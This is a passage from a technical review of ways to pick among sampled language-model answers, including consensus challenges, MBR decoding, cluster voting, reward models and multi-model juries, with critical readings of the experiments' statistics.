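Wang, Wang and Yang tested whether a model keeps a unanimous answer when given contrary evidence. The model writes search queries meant to find support for other answers, the system retrieves medical documents, and the model answers eight more times with those documents in the prompt. They tell it to play devil's advocate but don't require a new answer. The consensus flips if the majority no longer gives the original answer.

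With Qwen3-8B, 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong consensus answers flipped, depending on the test, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of correct ones. The contrary documents caused the difference. On MedQA, the devil's-advocate instruction alone flipped none of the 746 unanimous answers, and irrelevant documents flipped only 1% of the wrong ones. With the contrary documents and a neutral instruction, 12.0% of wrong answers and 3.6% of correct ones flipped.

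A flip is still weak evidence of an error, because correct answers are much more common than wrong ones. Of the 746 unanimous answers on MedQA, 100 were wrong. At the flip rates for the neutral instruction, about 12 wrong answers and 23 correct ones flipped. Declining to answer those 35 questions would reduce the error rate only from 13.4% to 12.4%.

The number of samples that keep the original answer is more informative than a flip alone. Wang, Wang and Yang combined this number with a measure of whether the written reasons support one another, on the idea that samples repeating a misconception will each contain a different justification. On MedQA, the combined score was higher for a correct unanimous answer than for a wrong one 68.5% of the time. They then used labelled questions to set a threshold intended to keep the error rate below 15%. The system answered 55% of the unanimous questions,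 with an error rate of 9.0%, and withheld roughly four correct answers for every wrong one. The challenge took a median of 114 seconds per question, compared with 72 for generating the original answers.

This tradeoff might suit a hospital that can refer the unanswered questions to a doctor. It would be less suitable where leaving a question unanswered is itself harmful.

Misleading documents can also overturn correct answers. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples. After they added context designed to mislead, such as other speakers agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. The damage was much smaller in the medical system because it searched a fixed collection of texts instead. For a system that searches the open web, the damage could fall between the two.

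Xu and colleagues propose also asking related questions, on the theory that a model that knows a fact well also knows the facts around it. In their experiment, misleading context was less likely to change a correct answer when the model knew more of the surrounding facts. But they tested only questions the model had answered correctly, and they built the related questions from the known correct answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can identify a wrong consensus.

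### Changing the prompt

If a model keeps giving the same answer to the same prompt, rewording the prompt may show that its preference for that answer depends on the wording. This takes little extra work, since the developer has to draw several samples anyway and can word the question differently for each.

Ding's data suggest that varying the prompt helps with some errors. GPT-4.1's samples strongly agreed on a wrong answer for at least one person's prompt on 50% of the GPQA questions, but for every person who tried the question on only 28%. On 48 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's majority chose the same option under three different orders only 35% of the time, so much of its agreement on a letter came from the letter's position. Shuffling the options between samples should spread out the votes that depend on position.

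But many misconceptions survive rewording. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes tests of GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions that were varied through changes such as paraphrases, relabelled options, irrelevant additions and translations. The models answered about nine in ten questions correctly. According to Bahuguna, 60% of the errors were at least 80% consistent across the variants, and most of those were identical in every variant.

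### Checking by running programs

For questions a program can answer, the model can write programs and use their output as evidence. Ma and Zhang tried this on contest problems. They replaced the original vote only if enough of eight programs produced the same alternative answer. Requiring five matching outputs corrected 2.8 wrong votes per 100 cases and replaced 0.7 correct ones with wrong answers. Requiring six corrected 2.6 wrong votes and replaced no correct ones.

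Running programs was more useful than sampling eight more written solutions, which rarely changed the vote, perhaps because code avoids some calculation errors that the model would repeat in prose. But about 22 votes in 100 were wrong, and the programs corrected only around an eighth of these. If the model misreads the problem and writes a program that computes the wrong quantity, the program will confirm the wrong answer. Programs also cannot correct a medical fact that the model has learned incorrectly.

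## Open-ended chat and the pull toward typical responses

A request for advice, a story or an explanation has no single correct answer, so oracle accuracy doesn't apply. Selection can still help if some responses in the pool are better than others and the selector tends to pick the better ones. Let σ be the standard deviation of quality among the responses to one prompt, and let ρ be the correlation between quality and the selector's scores. If the two have a joint normal distribution, picking the top-scoring response improves on a random choice by an average of

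gain = ρ · σ · m(N)

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.42 for eight responses, 2.04 for 30 and 2.34 for 64. If σ is one point on a ten-point scale and ρ is 0.2, choosing among 30 responses gains about 0.4 points. If the responses are more alike and σ is only 0.3, the gain falls to 0.12. Larger pools add little in either case, because m(N) grows slowly.

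Human ratings are expensive, so most experiments on chat use a strong language model to judge the selected responses. The judge's biases, such as a preference for long responses, can affect the results.

### Thirty samples from five Llama models

In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu and colleagues compared selectors on two chat tests, with GPT-4o as the judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions, and its score is the share of comparisons won against GPT-4's responses, corrected for length. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations, which the judge grades from 1 to 10. For every prompt, Wu and colleagues drew 30 responses at a temperature of 0.3 from each of five Llama chat models released in 2023 or 2024.

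They ran MBR decoding with several utility functions. One was Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to grade responses. They also used Prometheus to grade each response alone, which makes it a generative reward model. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval, then average gains over the temperature-zero response on both tests.

| Selector | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B | AlpacaEval gain | MT-Bench gain |
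|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature zero | 14.4% | 19.0% | 22.8% | 34.4% | 42.7% | – | – |
| MBR, Prometheus | 17.7% | 23.4% | 26.2% | 37.9% | 46.0% | +3.6 | +0.28 |
| Best-of-30, Prometheus | 16.4% | 20.8% | 25.0% | 35.5% | 44.3% | +1.7 | +0.13 |
| MBR, BERTScore | 16.2% | 20.5% | 24.4% | 35.7% | 44.0% | +1.5 | +0.08 |
| MBR, word overlap | 16.2% | 20.0% | 24.7% | 35.4% | 43.7% | +1.3 | +0.11 |
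| MBR, embeddings | 12.1% | 16.6% | 22.2% | 32.5% | 42.8% | −1.4 | +0.03 |
| Longest response | 10.5% | 15.2% | 19.8% | 29.8% | 40.4% | −3.5 | −0.04 |

The selectors in the last four rows use no trained judge, since neither BERTScore nor the embedding model was trained to rate responses. The best of them raised the average win rate by 1.5 points, less than half the gain from MBR decoding with Prometheus.

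Selecting by word overlap or BERTScore beat the temperature-zero response with all five models, so the gains are probably real. But a developer may be able to get much the same benefit from a single sample. Wu and colleagues also drew single responses using only the most likely tokens at each step, those whose probabilities add up to 50%. At a temperature of 0.3, these responses won 15.3% of comparisons for Llama-2-7B and 24.9% for Llama-2-70B, compared with 16.2% and 24.7% when choosing among 30 ordinary samples by word overlap.

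The embedding result depends on the embedding model. In a further test on the smallest and largest Llama-2 models, one alternative embedding model gained 1.6 points and another lost 0.5. Wu and colleagues suggest that embedding models miss small differences between similar responses.

USC also helped a little. Wu and colleagues used the newer Llama 3.1 models to fit all 30 responses into one prompt. The win rate rose from 34.2% to 37.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.1% to 43.7% for the 70-billion one. MBR decoding with Prometheus reached 40.2% and 45.8% on the same models. For USC, they prompted the model to ignore quality and pick the most representative response, so a typical response was on average somewhat better than the temperature-zero one.

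### Grading against other samples

Wu and colleagues found that five other judges, like Prometheus, chose better responses when they compared samples than when they graded each one alone. Llama-3-70B, for example, improved the average MT-Bench score by 0.41 points when it used the other samples as references and by 0.06 when it graded each response alone.

They suggest that MBR decoding may do better because the judge grades more accurately when it has another response for comparison, and because averaging over many comparisons cancels some of its mistakes. Prometheus gives whole-number grades from 1 to 5, so single grades also produce many ties. The comparison isn't quite fair to single grading, because MBR decoding needs nearly 900 judge calls for 30 responses, while grading each response once needs 30. Averaging 30 grades for each response would show how much of the advantage comes from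 the extra calls.

The experiment's best evidence for a selector that uses only the original model comes from two of these tests, in which the model judged its own responses. Llama-3-8B scored 7.54 on MT-Bench at temperature zero, 7.60 when it graded its samples one at a time, and 7.80 when it compared them with each other. For Llama-3-70B, the scores were 8.29, 8.35 and 8.52. MT-Bench has only 80 conversations, but comparing samples worked best for both models.

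Even the successful judges ranked responses quite differently from GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o score the 30 samples for each of the first MT-Bench questions. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.12 with those from MBR decoding using Prometheus, and 0.14 when MBR used Llama-3-70B. The formula above shows how such a weak correlation can still produce a gain when choosing among 30 samples. It may also explain why win rates stopped rising at about 20 samples, since m(N) increases by only 9% between 20 and 30.

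Four volunteers compared some of the responses from Llama-2-70B. On 60 prompts, they preferred the response chosen by MBR decoding with Prometheus 18 times and the temperature-zero response 10 times, and rated the rest equal. When best-of-30 with Prometheus chose the response instead, the count was 13 to 11. Both results agree in direction with GPT-4o's judgements, but either margin could be due to chance.

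### Comparisons with trained reward models

Choosing responses with Starling-RM-7B, a reward model trained specifically to rank chat responses, raised the average MT-Bench score by 0.34 points. MBR decoding with Prometheus raised it slightly less, by 0.28, and word overlap raised it by 0.11. Starling gives continuous scores, which can separate responses that Prometheus would grade equally.

*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models more directly with a selector that has no trained judge. The researchers drew 128 responses per prompt from a chat version of Mistral 7B, using 805 instructions from AlpacaFarm and 2,000 prompts from Anthropic's conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. For each prompt, they compared the response that MBR decoding picked by sentence embeddings with the one that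 a reward model picked. They used another reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, to decide which was better.

The table gives the share of comparisons that MBR decoding won, with the share for a randomly chosen response in brackets.

| Opponent: best-of-128 with | AlpacaFarm | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 36.0% (20.5%) | 41.4% (23.6%) | 40.8% (26.7%) |
| SHP-Large | 42.8% (30.3%) | 39.2% (23.7%) | 57.4% (52.7%) |
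| SHP-XL | 40.8% (29.4%) | 33.2% (15.1%) | 50.7% (46.3%) |
| PairRM | 39.1% (27.1%) | 40.0% (23.3%) | 42.7% (28.0%) |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 13.0% (3.0%) | 6.1% (0.8%) | 14.8% (7.1%) |

MBR decoding beat random choice in every case but lost to the reward model in 13 of 15. Both exceptions were on harmlessness, against reward models whose rankings barely correlated with Eurus's (0.09 and 0.14). One of those reward models did worse on harmlessness than random choice. Against RM-Mistral-7B, the strongest of the five, MBR decoding won at most 15% of comparisons.

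The experiment favours reward models, because a reward model, Eurus, also did the final scoring. RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus agreed so closely on helpfulness that a random response beat RM-Mistral-7B's choice less than 1% of the time. Both models may track human preferences well, or they may have learned the same biases from similar data. Human judges might well have given the embedding method more wins. But with a gap this large between the methods, the results don't suggest that similarity alone can compete with a good reward model on chat.

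### Semantic cluster voting

There is little to gain from choosing among responses that are nearly the same. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) tested how often this happens with a method called semantic cluster voting. It turns each response into a vector with a sentence-embedding model and merges the closest groups of vectors step by step. It stops where the distance between merges jumps the most, then returns the most central response in the largest group. For mathematics, it embeds only the final answers and returns the most frequent answer in the largest group. The method resembles ModeX, which Choi and Li tested on summaries, programs and mathematics but not on chat.

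Ahmed and Elafifi used three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters and up to 64 samples per prompt. For 120 open-ended prompts, such as requests for creative writing or brainstorming, GPT-4o-mini graded the responses from 1 to 10. As a control, they included 50 problems from MATH-500. The scores in the table are averages over two runs.

| Model | Open-ended, one response | Open-ended, USC | Open-ended, cluster voting | Maths, one response | Maths, cluster voting |
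|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.62 | 7.85 | 7.91 | 59% | 74% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.83 | 8.01 | 8.12 | 23% | 52% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.92 | 8.15 | 8.10 | 19% | 29% |

Cluster voting raised scores on open-ended prompts by at most 0.30 points on a 10-point scale. With 32 samples, it raised Qwen's accuracy on a larger set of 200 mathematics problems from 59.0% to 67.5%. On another 80 questions that call for long factual answers, mostly from TruthfulQA, no selector reliably beat a single response.

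Even the small open-ended gains in the table are somewhat overstated, because each selector's score is its best over six pool sizes. These include a pool of one, so no selector could score below a single response. In the main run with Qwen, cluster voting's gain was clearly above zero only with 64 samples, where it was 0.24 points. USC gained 0.33 points with eight samples but nothing with 64, perhaps because the prompt was longer.

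The contrast with mathematics, however, is partly due to the different units. The judge's scores had a standard deviation of 2.37 points, so a gain of 0.30 points is about an eighth of a standard deviation. For right-or-wrong answers at 59% accuracy, a gain of 8.5 percentage points is about a sixth of a standard deviation. The gains on the smaller mathematics set were larger, at 10 to 29 percentage points. Voting therefore probably does help more in mathematics, but the raw gains exaggerate the difference.

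### Less variety after instruction tuning

Ahmed and Elafifi blame the small gains on a lack of variety. For a typical open-ended prompt, the largest group held 97% of the responses from the Qwen chat model. For the base model, which has learned only to continue text, the figure was 38%. Developers turn a base model into a chat model by training it further on instructions and good responses (instruction tuning), and often then on human preferences. Ahmed and Elafifi cite earlier research that links both kinds of training to less varied output.

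One prompt was "Should I buy a horse?" All 64 responses began in much the same way and differed mainly in the factors they listed. Clustering put 98% of them in one group. It had almost no effect on such pools. Choosing the most central of all 64 responses without clustering scored 7.91 on open-ended prompts, compared with 7.93 with it.

A larger model would not necessarily give more varied responses. With Qwen's 7-billion-parameter chat model, all the responses to a typical prompt fell into one group, though this check used only 20 prompts.

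The exact figures are less certain than the pattern. Ahmed and Elafifi say they come from eight samples per prompt, but eight samples can't produce a median of 97%, which would fit 62 out of 64. The comparison may mix pools of different sizes. In a separate test on 40 prompts, the largest group held 75% of the base model's responses and 100% of the chat model's, a much smaller difference. The measure also exaggerates agreement, since two responses with the same layout can have similar vectors even when their advice differs.

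Instruction tuning may not be the only cause of the difference. The chat model is also more capable than the base model, and Ahmed and Elafifi gave the base model plain text instead of the usual chat format. They compared base and chat versions only for Qwen.

### Why a higher temperature didn't help

When Ahmed and Elafifi raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5, the average score of a single response fell by 0.81 points. Cluster voting recovered about 0.17 points, which left the result 0.64 points below a single response at temperature 1.0.

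Sampling from the base model had the same drawback. On the 40 prompts, cluster voting raised the base model's score from 5.53 to 6.20. This gain was larger than for any of the chat models, but too uncertain to rely on. A single response from the chat model scored higher, at 7.75.

Wu and colleagues found a similar limit with Llama-2-70B. MBR decoding with Prometheus improved as they raised the temperature to about T = 1.0, then quickly got worse, so a moderate increase may still help. Ahmed and Elafifi did not try other ways of adding variety, such as using several prompts, and their evidence on quality comes only from very small models. Stronger models may write varied responses that are all good.

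### Why the most central response wins

Suppose the utility function is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, and eᵢ is the embedding of response i, scaled to length 1. The average similarity of response i to the pool is then

(1/N) Σⱼ eᵢ · eⱼ = eᵢ · ē

where ē is the average of all the embeddings. MBR decoding therefore picks the response that points most nearly in the direction of the average. Quality affects the choice only if good responses tend to lie closer to the average than bad ones.

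That is often true when a question has one correct answer, or when bad responses have rare faults, such as a sudden change of language. But writing can also be unusual because it is very good. If nine poems about the sea compare it to a mirror and a tenth uses a fresh image, a selector based on similarity will almost certainly pick one of the nine.

Using a judge model doesn't necessarily remove the pull toward typical responses. When Wu and colleagues used Llama-3 as the judge in MBR decoding, they told it that another sample was the best possible answer, written by a human expert, and that a good response should "share the content and style of the reference answer". A response that was better because it took a different approach could therefore score lower for being different. The instructions for Prometheus favoured originality more, since they listed creativity among the qualities to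 consider.

A reward model can pick an unusual response if it recognises the quality, but it may also have learned to prefer conventional ones.

### Compromises between two kinds of reply

The most central response may also be a poor compromise. Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025), in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, give the example of a customer whose new router keeps losing its connection. The prompt asks a support model for either a list of steps to fix the router or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. Of six responses, two list steps, three are emails, and one mixes a few steps with a line for an email. MBR decoding picks the mixed response, the only one that breaks the instruction.

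For example, suppose two responses of the same kind have a similarity of 0.6, a list and an email have a similarity of 0.1 to each other, and the mixture has a similarity of 0.4 to every other response.

| Response | Average similarity | Average if scores below 0.5 count as zero |
|---|---|---|
| List of steps | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Email | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Mixture | 0.40 | 0 |

The last column uses one of three remedies that Eikema and colleagues propose. The first ignores low similarities, so that a response can't win by slightly resembling all the others. The second, like ModeX, chooses a response from the largest group. The third multiplies each similarity by a second similarity score, which comes from an embedding model that the researchers trained to recognise features such as a response's emotion or layout.

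To measure the problem, they built 3,000 artificial pools with equal numbers of several kinds of response, such as questions and statements, or lists and paragraphs. They then checked whether the response MBR decoding picked from the full pool was also its pick among responses of the same kind. This was true in only 36% of pools with BERTScore as the utility function and 48% with BLEURT. Grouping the responses first raised these figures by 37 and 28 percentage points. Because this measure uses the same utility function throughout, it doesn't show that readers would find the other choices worse.

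Eikema and colleagues then tested the remedies on ordinary chat prompts, drawing 30 samples per prompt from the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They used BERTScore as the basic utility function. The table gives the win rates against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on AlpacaEval and against GPT-4o on MT-Bench.

| Test | Plain MBR | Ignoring low similarities | Largest group | Second similarity |
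|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 96.5% | 96.1% | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| MT-Bench, one turn | 76.3% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 78.8% |
| MT-Bench, two turns | 71.3% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 74.4% |

The gain from 76.3% to 90.0% is a difference of 11 prompts out of 80. It may have been partly luck, because the same remedy brought no improvement on two-turn conversations or on AlpacaEval. Prometheus, which judged these comparisons, preferred OLMo 2 to the much stronger GPT-4o in at least 70% of them, so its preferences probably don't reflect quality closely.

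If compromises were a common cause of bad choices, the remedies should help most on prompts with varied responses. Eikema and colleagues looked for this pattern in the chat tests and found no clear trend. Their artificial pools contain far more variety than Ahmed and Elafifi found in the output of small chat models. Compromises between different kinds of reply can't occur when a model always writes the same kind.

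### Length and common words

Whether MBR decoding favours long or short responses depends on the utility function. Similarity measures based on precision, the share of the candidate that also appears in the reference, favour short candidates because they contain fewer words that could fail to match. Measures based on recall, the share of the reference that appears in the candidate, favour long candidates because they cover more. For example, a ten-word candidate whose words all appear in a 20-word reference has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%.

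Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, measured the effect with 100 samples per sentence. In German-to-French translation, the human translations averaged 20.2 tokens. MBR decoding produced 18.0 tokens with a version of chrF that emphasises precision and 20.9 with one that emphasises recall. When precision and recall had equal weight, the chosen translations were still shorter than the human ones.

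MBR decoding also overused common words and underused rare ones, though less than beam search did. Müller and Sennrich explain that a rare word appears in few of the samples, so a translation that contains it matches fewer of the others. Individual samples had the most accurate mix of common and rare words but the worst overall quality, so the better translations came with some loss of unusual wording.

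The same mechanism prevents some serious errors. In one experiment, Müller and Sennrich corrupted the training data by leaving about 10% of the sentences untranslated. Beam search then copied the original sentence about half the time, while MBR decoding did so less than 10% of the time. MBR also produced fewer hallucinations, meaning fluent translations unrelated to the original, when the subject differed from the training data. Copies and hallucinations rarely resemble the other samples, so MBR tends not to choose them.

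In chat, MBR decoding with embeddings tended to pick long responses. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is why it did badly on AlpacaEval, which corrects for length, but not on MT-Bench, which doesn't. Length alone wasn't a useful guide in their tests, and picking the longest response never beat a single sample in Ahmed and Elafifi's experiment.

A developer can build a selector's preferences into a model by training it on the selected responses. Wu and colleagues trained Llama-2 models to favour the response that MBR decoding with Prometheus ranked highest over the one it ranked lowest. After three rounds, the 13-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval had risen from 8.2% to 15.3%, without any selection at the time of use. Its responses also grew longer in every round. Training on choices made by word overlap instead produced no substantial gain.

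### Predictable wording

Selectors based on token probabilities can favour familiar wording even when they don't compare responses with one another. In *Confidence, Not Perplexity*, Parupudi (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini 99 creative prompts, such as a request to describe the colour blue to a blind person. For each prompt, the model wrote one response at temperature 0.1 and one at 1.1. The low-temperature response scored better on perplexity every time.

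Parupudi proposes a different score, which multiplies the probability of each chosen token by the standard deviation of the three highest probabilities at that position, then averages the products over the response. The high-temperature version scored better for 19% of the prompts.

The result with perplexity is almost inevitable, because a low temperature makes the model choose more probable tokens. The experiment shows that a developer who mixes samples from different temperatures and selects by perplexity will probably return the most predictable ones, losing the variety that higher temperatures add. Nobody rated the responses for creativity or quality, so the experiment doesn't show whether selecting by either score gives good responses.

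### Gains on writing tasks

Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the AlpacaEval prompts into ten categories, and found that MBR decoding with Prometheus improved results in most of them. The gains were largest for technical writing, recommendations and creative writing, even though creative writing might be expected to suffer most if selection favours typical responses. Gains were smaller for mathematics and code.

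Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning tasks have a stricter standard, so a pool contains fewer good responses, and that the judge has more trouble recognising the good ones. Some of the differences between categories may be noise, since only about 26 prompts were mathematical and about 95 asked for creative writing.

The finding doesn't rule out a pull toward typical responses, because a selector can choose a better response than the temperature-zero one and still miss the best in the pool. The breakdown also covers only MBR decoding with Prometheus, whose instructions mention depth and creativity. It doesn't include selectors that measure similarity alone.

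GPT-4o judged the responses one prompt at a time, which can't show whether a selector makes a model's writing more repetitive from one user to the next. Wu and colleagues did measure the variety of words within each response. The number of different words divided by the total was 0.521 for MBR decoding and 0.514 at temperature zero, so the responses MBR chose had at least as varied a vocabulary. However, this ratio doesn't measure similarity between responses, and ten stories could each use varied words but have the same plot.

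### Minority views

On questions where reasonable people disagree, choosing the most typical response removes less common opinions. Suppose a model argues for one side of a dispute in 70% of its responses and for the other in 30%. Users who each receive a single sample will see the minority view 30% of the time. If a selector draws 15 samples and returns one from the side with more samples, they will see it only 5% of the time. With 64 samples, they will almost never see it.

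Ahmed and Elafifi warn that the method normally works this way. The user also sees no sign that the pool contained other views. If instruction tuning has already made a minority view less common in the model's output, the selector makes it even rarer.

They did not measure how many views their selector removed. The loss was probably small, since the responses were already so alike. It could be much larger for a developer who deliberately draws varied responses and then returns only the most typical one.

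## Comparison with reward models on questions with checkable answers

When a program can match final answers, a reward model is worth the extra compute only if it outperforms a simple vote. How often it does varies between experiments, depending on how hard the questions are for the generator, whether the reward model is competent in the subject, and whether the comparison counts the compute used for scoring.

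### What a fair comparison needs

The vote and the reward model should choose from the same sample pool, since otherwise better candidates could be mistaken for better selection. The results should also include the oracle accuracy, to show how much room for improvement the vote leaves.

The comparison should include the computation used for scoring. An ordinary reward model uses about as many operations per parameter to process a token as a language model uses to generate one, although scoring is faster because the reward model processes all the tokens at once. A 7-billion-parameter reward model therefore adds about 10% to the computation for each response from a 70-billion-parameter generator. With a 7-billion-parameter generator, a 72-billion-parameter reward model increases the computation per response to about 11 times what generation alone requires.

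Many public reward models for reasoning were trained on mathematics problems, so a comparison should include other subjects. It should also fix the rule for combining step scores in advance. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, applied two rules to the same step scores from a Qwen process reward model, with 32 responses per question. One rule multiplies the scores, which penalises solutions with many steps, and the other takes their geometric mean, which corrects for the number of steps. The two rules picked different responses to 216 of 500 MATH-500 problems, but their accuracy was similar, with 372 and 369 correct. Even so, a researcher who tries several rules and reports the best one gives the reward model an unfair advantage.

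Selection accuracy is also an incomplete test of a process reward model. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) warns that selection accuracy depends more on judging the final outcome than on finding faulty steps. A model that selects answers less accurately than voting may still be good at locating errors.

### Four trained verifiers and a jury

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, compared voting with four trained verifiers on the same pools of responses. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 responses to each question at a temperature of 0.8. The verifiers were AceMath, which scores whole solutions; ThinkPRM, which writes out its assessment of each step; and two process reward models from Qwen. Liu also had Qwen3-235B grade each of its own responses once, from 0 to 10.

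The final selector is a jury of three other models: DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each juror solves the question once without seeing the candidates. A candidate's score is the number of jurors who reached the same answer, and ties go to the more frequent answer in the pool. If no juror's answer matches any candidate's, the method becomes an ordinary vote.

| Selector | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 (30 problems) | AIME 2025 (30 problems) | GPQA (198 questions) |
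|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 95.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Self-scoring | 93.2% | 30.0% | 33.3% | 26.3% |
| Qwen process reward model, 7B | 92.8% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 29.3% |
| Qwen process reward model, 72B | 94.6% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 32.3% |
| AceMath, 72B | 95.6% | 56.7% | 36.7% | 30.3% |
| ThinkPRM, 14B | 93.6% | 33.3% | 36.7% | 26.8% |
| Jury | 96.6% | 56.7% | 40.0% | 35.9% |
| Oracle | 98.6% | 56.7% | 43.3% | 53.0% |

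On MATH-500, only AceMath beat the vote, and only by two problems, although all four verifiers specialise in mathematics. AceMath's lead was larger on the harder problems of AIME 2024, where it solved 17 of the 30 and the vote solved 11. It chose correctly from every AIME pool that contained a correct response. On GPQA, which covers science, all four verifiers did worse than the vote.

The jury came first or tied for first on all four tests, but several of its leads are small. It beat AceMath by five problems on MATH-500 and the vote by five questions on GPQA. Either difference could be due to chance. Another table in the paper lists the jury's score on AIME 2025 as 33.3% instead of 40.0%, which would tie it with the vote.

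Liu gives a p-value of 0.001 for the jury's lead over the vote on AIME 2024, which overstates the evidence. The jury solved every problem that any selector could have solved, so it had six wins over the vote and no losses. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of the jury winning all six would be 1 in 64, or about 0.016.

The OlympiadBench test gives better evidence because it is larger, with 674 problems. The jury scored 72.6% and the vote 65.4%, a difference of about 49 problems. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the generator, the scores were 76.9% and 72.1%. Liu did not run the trained verifiers on this test, so it supports only the jury's advantage over voting.

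The GPQA scores are suspiciously low. The three jurors and Qwen scored 36.9% when they voted on their own answers, but Sedoc and colleagues measured 83.3% for a vote among samples from Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone. Liu's examples suggest that the models answered in free text instead of choosing an option. In one example, the grader rejected a sentence containing both correct pH values because the answer key listed only the numbers.

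The added difficulty of free-text answers probably doesn't explain the whole gap. When Chen (2026) removed the options from 79 GPQA questions in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, average accuracy fell only from 66% to 51%. Liu's grader may therefore have rejected many correct answers. Strict matching would also favour the vote and the jury over the reward models, because an answer in a common format is more likely to match both other answers and the key. The GPQA results are weak evidence that reward models fail outside mathematics.

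Self-scoring did badly throughout, but Liu had the model grade each response only once. Earlier experiments showed that repeated checks and pairwise comparisons can work much better.

### Other models' knowledge

A jury can recognise a correct answer partly because its members can solve problems that the generator usually gets wrong. On AIME 2024, the four models solved 21 problems by voting on their own answers, four more than the oracle could solve by choosing from Qwen's responses. A developer with access to all four models would have done better to return the answer they voted for than to use it to choose among Qwen's responses.

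Removing Claude or Kimi, the stronger members, from the jury of four lowered its accuracy on this test from 70% to 50%, while removing Qwen or DeepSeek raised it to 77%. Part of the jury's advantage therefore comes from having better models.

Liu tried to separate this from the benefit of having different models by comparing panels of several samples from a single model with mixed panels of one sample from each of several models. Both kinds of panel had the same average accuracy. The mixed panels scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, but the difference ranged from −0.8 to 3.6 points on AIME 2025 and GPQA.

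The jury needs no training data or reward model, but three more large models must each solve every question. Liu reduces the number of calls by asking two models first and the other two only if the first two disagree. On MATH-500, this averaged 2.2 calls per problem and matched the full panel's accuracy of 95.6%.

### How correlated errors limit a jury

Liu predicts a panel's accuracy from three measurements:

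- a, the average accuracy of its members
- ρ, the average correlation between two members' errors, where 0 means that one member's errors say nothing about another's and 1 means that they always fail together
- s, the chance that a wrong member gives the most common wrong answer

In this model, questions differ in difficulty, so each has its own chance p of being answered correctly. The model draws p from a beta distribution, which covers numbers between 0 and 1, with parameters ak and (1 − a)k, where k = 1/ρ − 1. Each of the M members is correct with probability p. A small k pushes p towards 0 or 1, so the members tend to succeed or fail together.

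The shared-error floor is the chance that every member gives the same wrong answer. No rule based on agreement can detect these errors. All M members have to be wrong, and all have to choose the common wrong answer, so

floor = sᴹ × Πⱼ [(1 − a)k + j] / (k + j), for j from 0 to M − 1

Suppose four ensemble members are each right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, all four would be wrong on only 0.16% of questions. Liu measured an average correlation of 0.47 between models from different families and 0.68 between samples from one model. At those values, all four would be wrong on 6.4% of questions with different models and 11.2% with samples from one model. Using different models nearly halves the rate of joint failure, but the rate is still 40 times what it would be with independent errors.

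The floor also depends on how widely the wrong answers scatter. With ρ = 0.47, all four members give the same wrong answer on 0.4% of questions when s = 0.5 and on 4.2% when s = 0.9.

A version of the model that allows for several common wrong answers predicted the panel's accuracy with an average error of 2.8 percentage points across seven tests. It overestimated accuracy on the hardest tests, predicting 53% on AIME 2025 when the panel scored 43%. Liu calls the model parameter-free because nothing in it is fitted to the panel's accuracy, but measuring a, ρ and s requires questions with known answers.

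The table shows how often Liu's panel agreed unanimously on a wrong answer.

| Test | Unanimous and wrong, all questions | Wrong, when unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MATH-500 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 4.0% | 7.5% |
| GPQA | 3.0% | 23.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 14.3% | 29.8% |

The last column is more useful for deciding whether to trust an answer. GPQA has a low floor partly because the panel was unanimous on only 13% of its questions. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, so fewer different wrong answers are possible.

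The GPQA figure is based on only six questions, and Liu found that two of the answers marked wrong were correct but in an unexpected format. In a third case, all four models gave an energy per mole, while the answer key listed it per gram. The floor on GPQA may therefore reflect the models' shared habits in presenting answers as much as shared scientific misconceptions.

### When different models fail together

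Chen measured joint failure in a much larger group of 67 models. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems, so even a perfect choice among their answers would fail on 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted only about 2%, so pairwise correlations don't fully capture how often all the models fail together. The gap between the predicted and measured rates grows with the number of models, so it matters less for a jury of three or four.

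For each of 130 multiple-choice GPQA questions, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer. When Chen removed the options, there were 10 questions out of 79 that no model got right. Some of the apparent coverage on the multiple-choice version probably came from lucky guesses.

Adding a model with different errors can still hurt if it is much weaker. Chen tried every group of three from a pool of 15 models. On average, a vote among the three scored 10 percentage points below the group's best member on a hard test and 2 points below it on an easier one. In Kallem's *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026), a vote among three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters also scored below the best of them, by 3.5 points.

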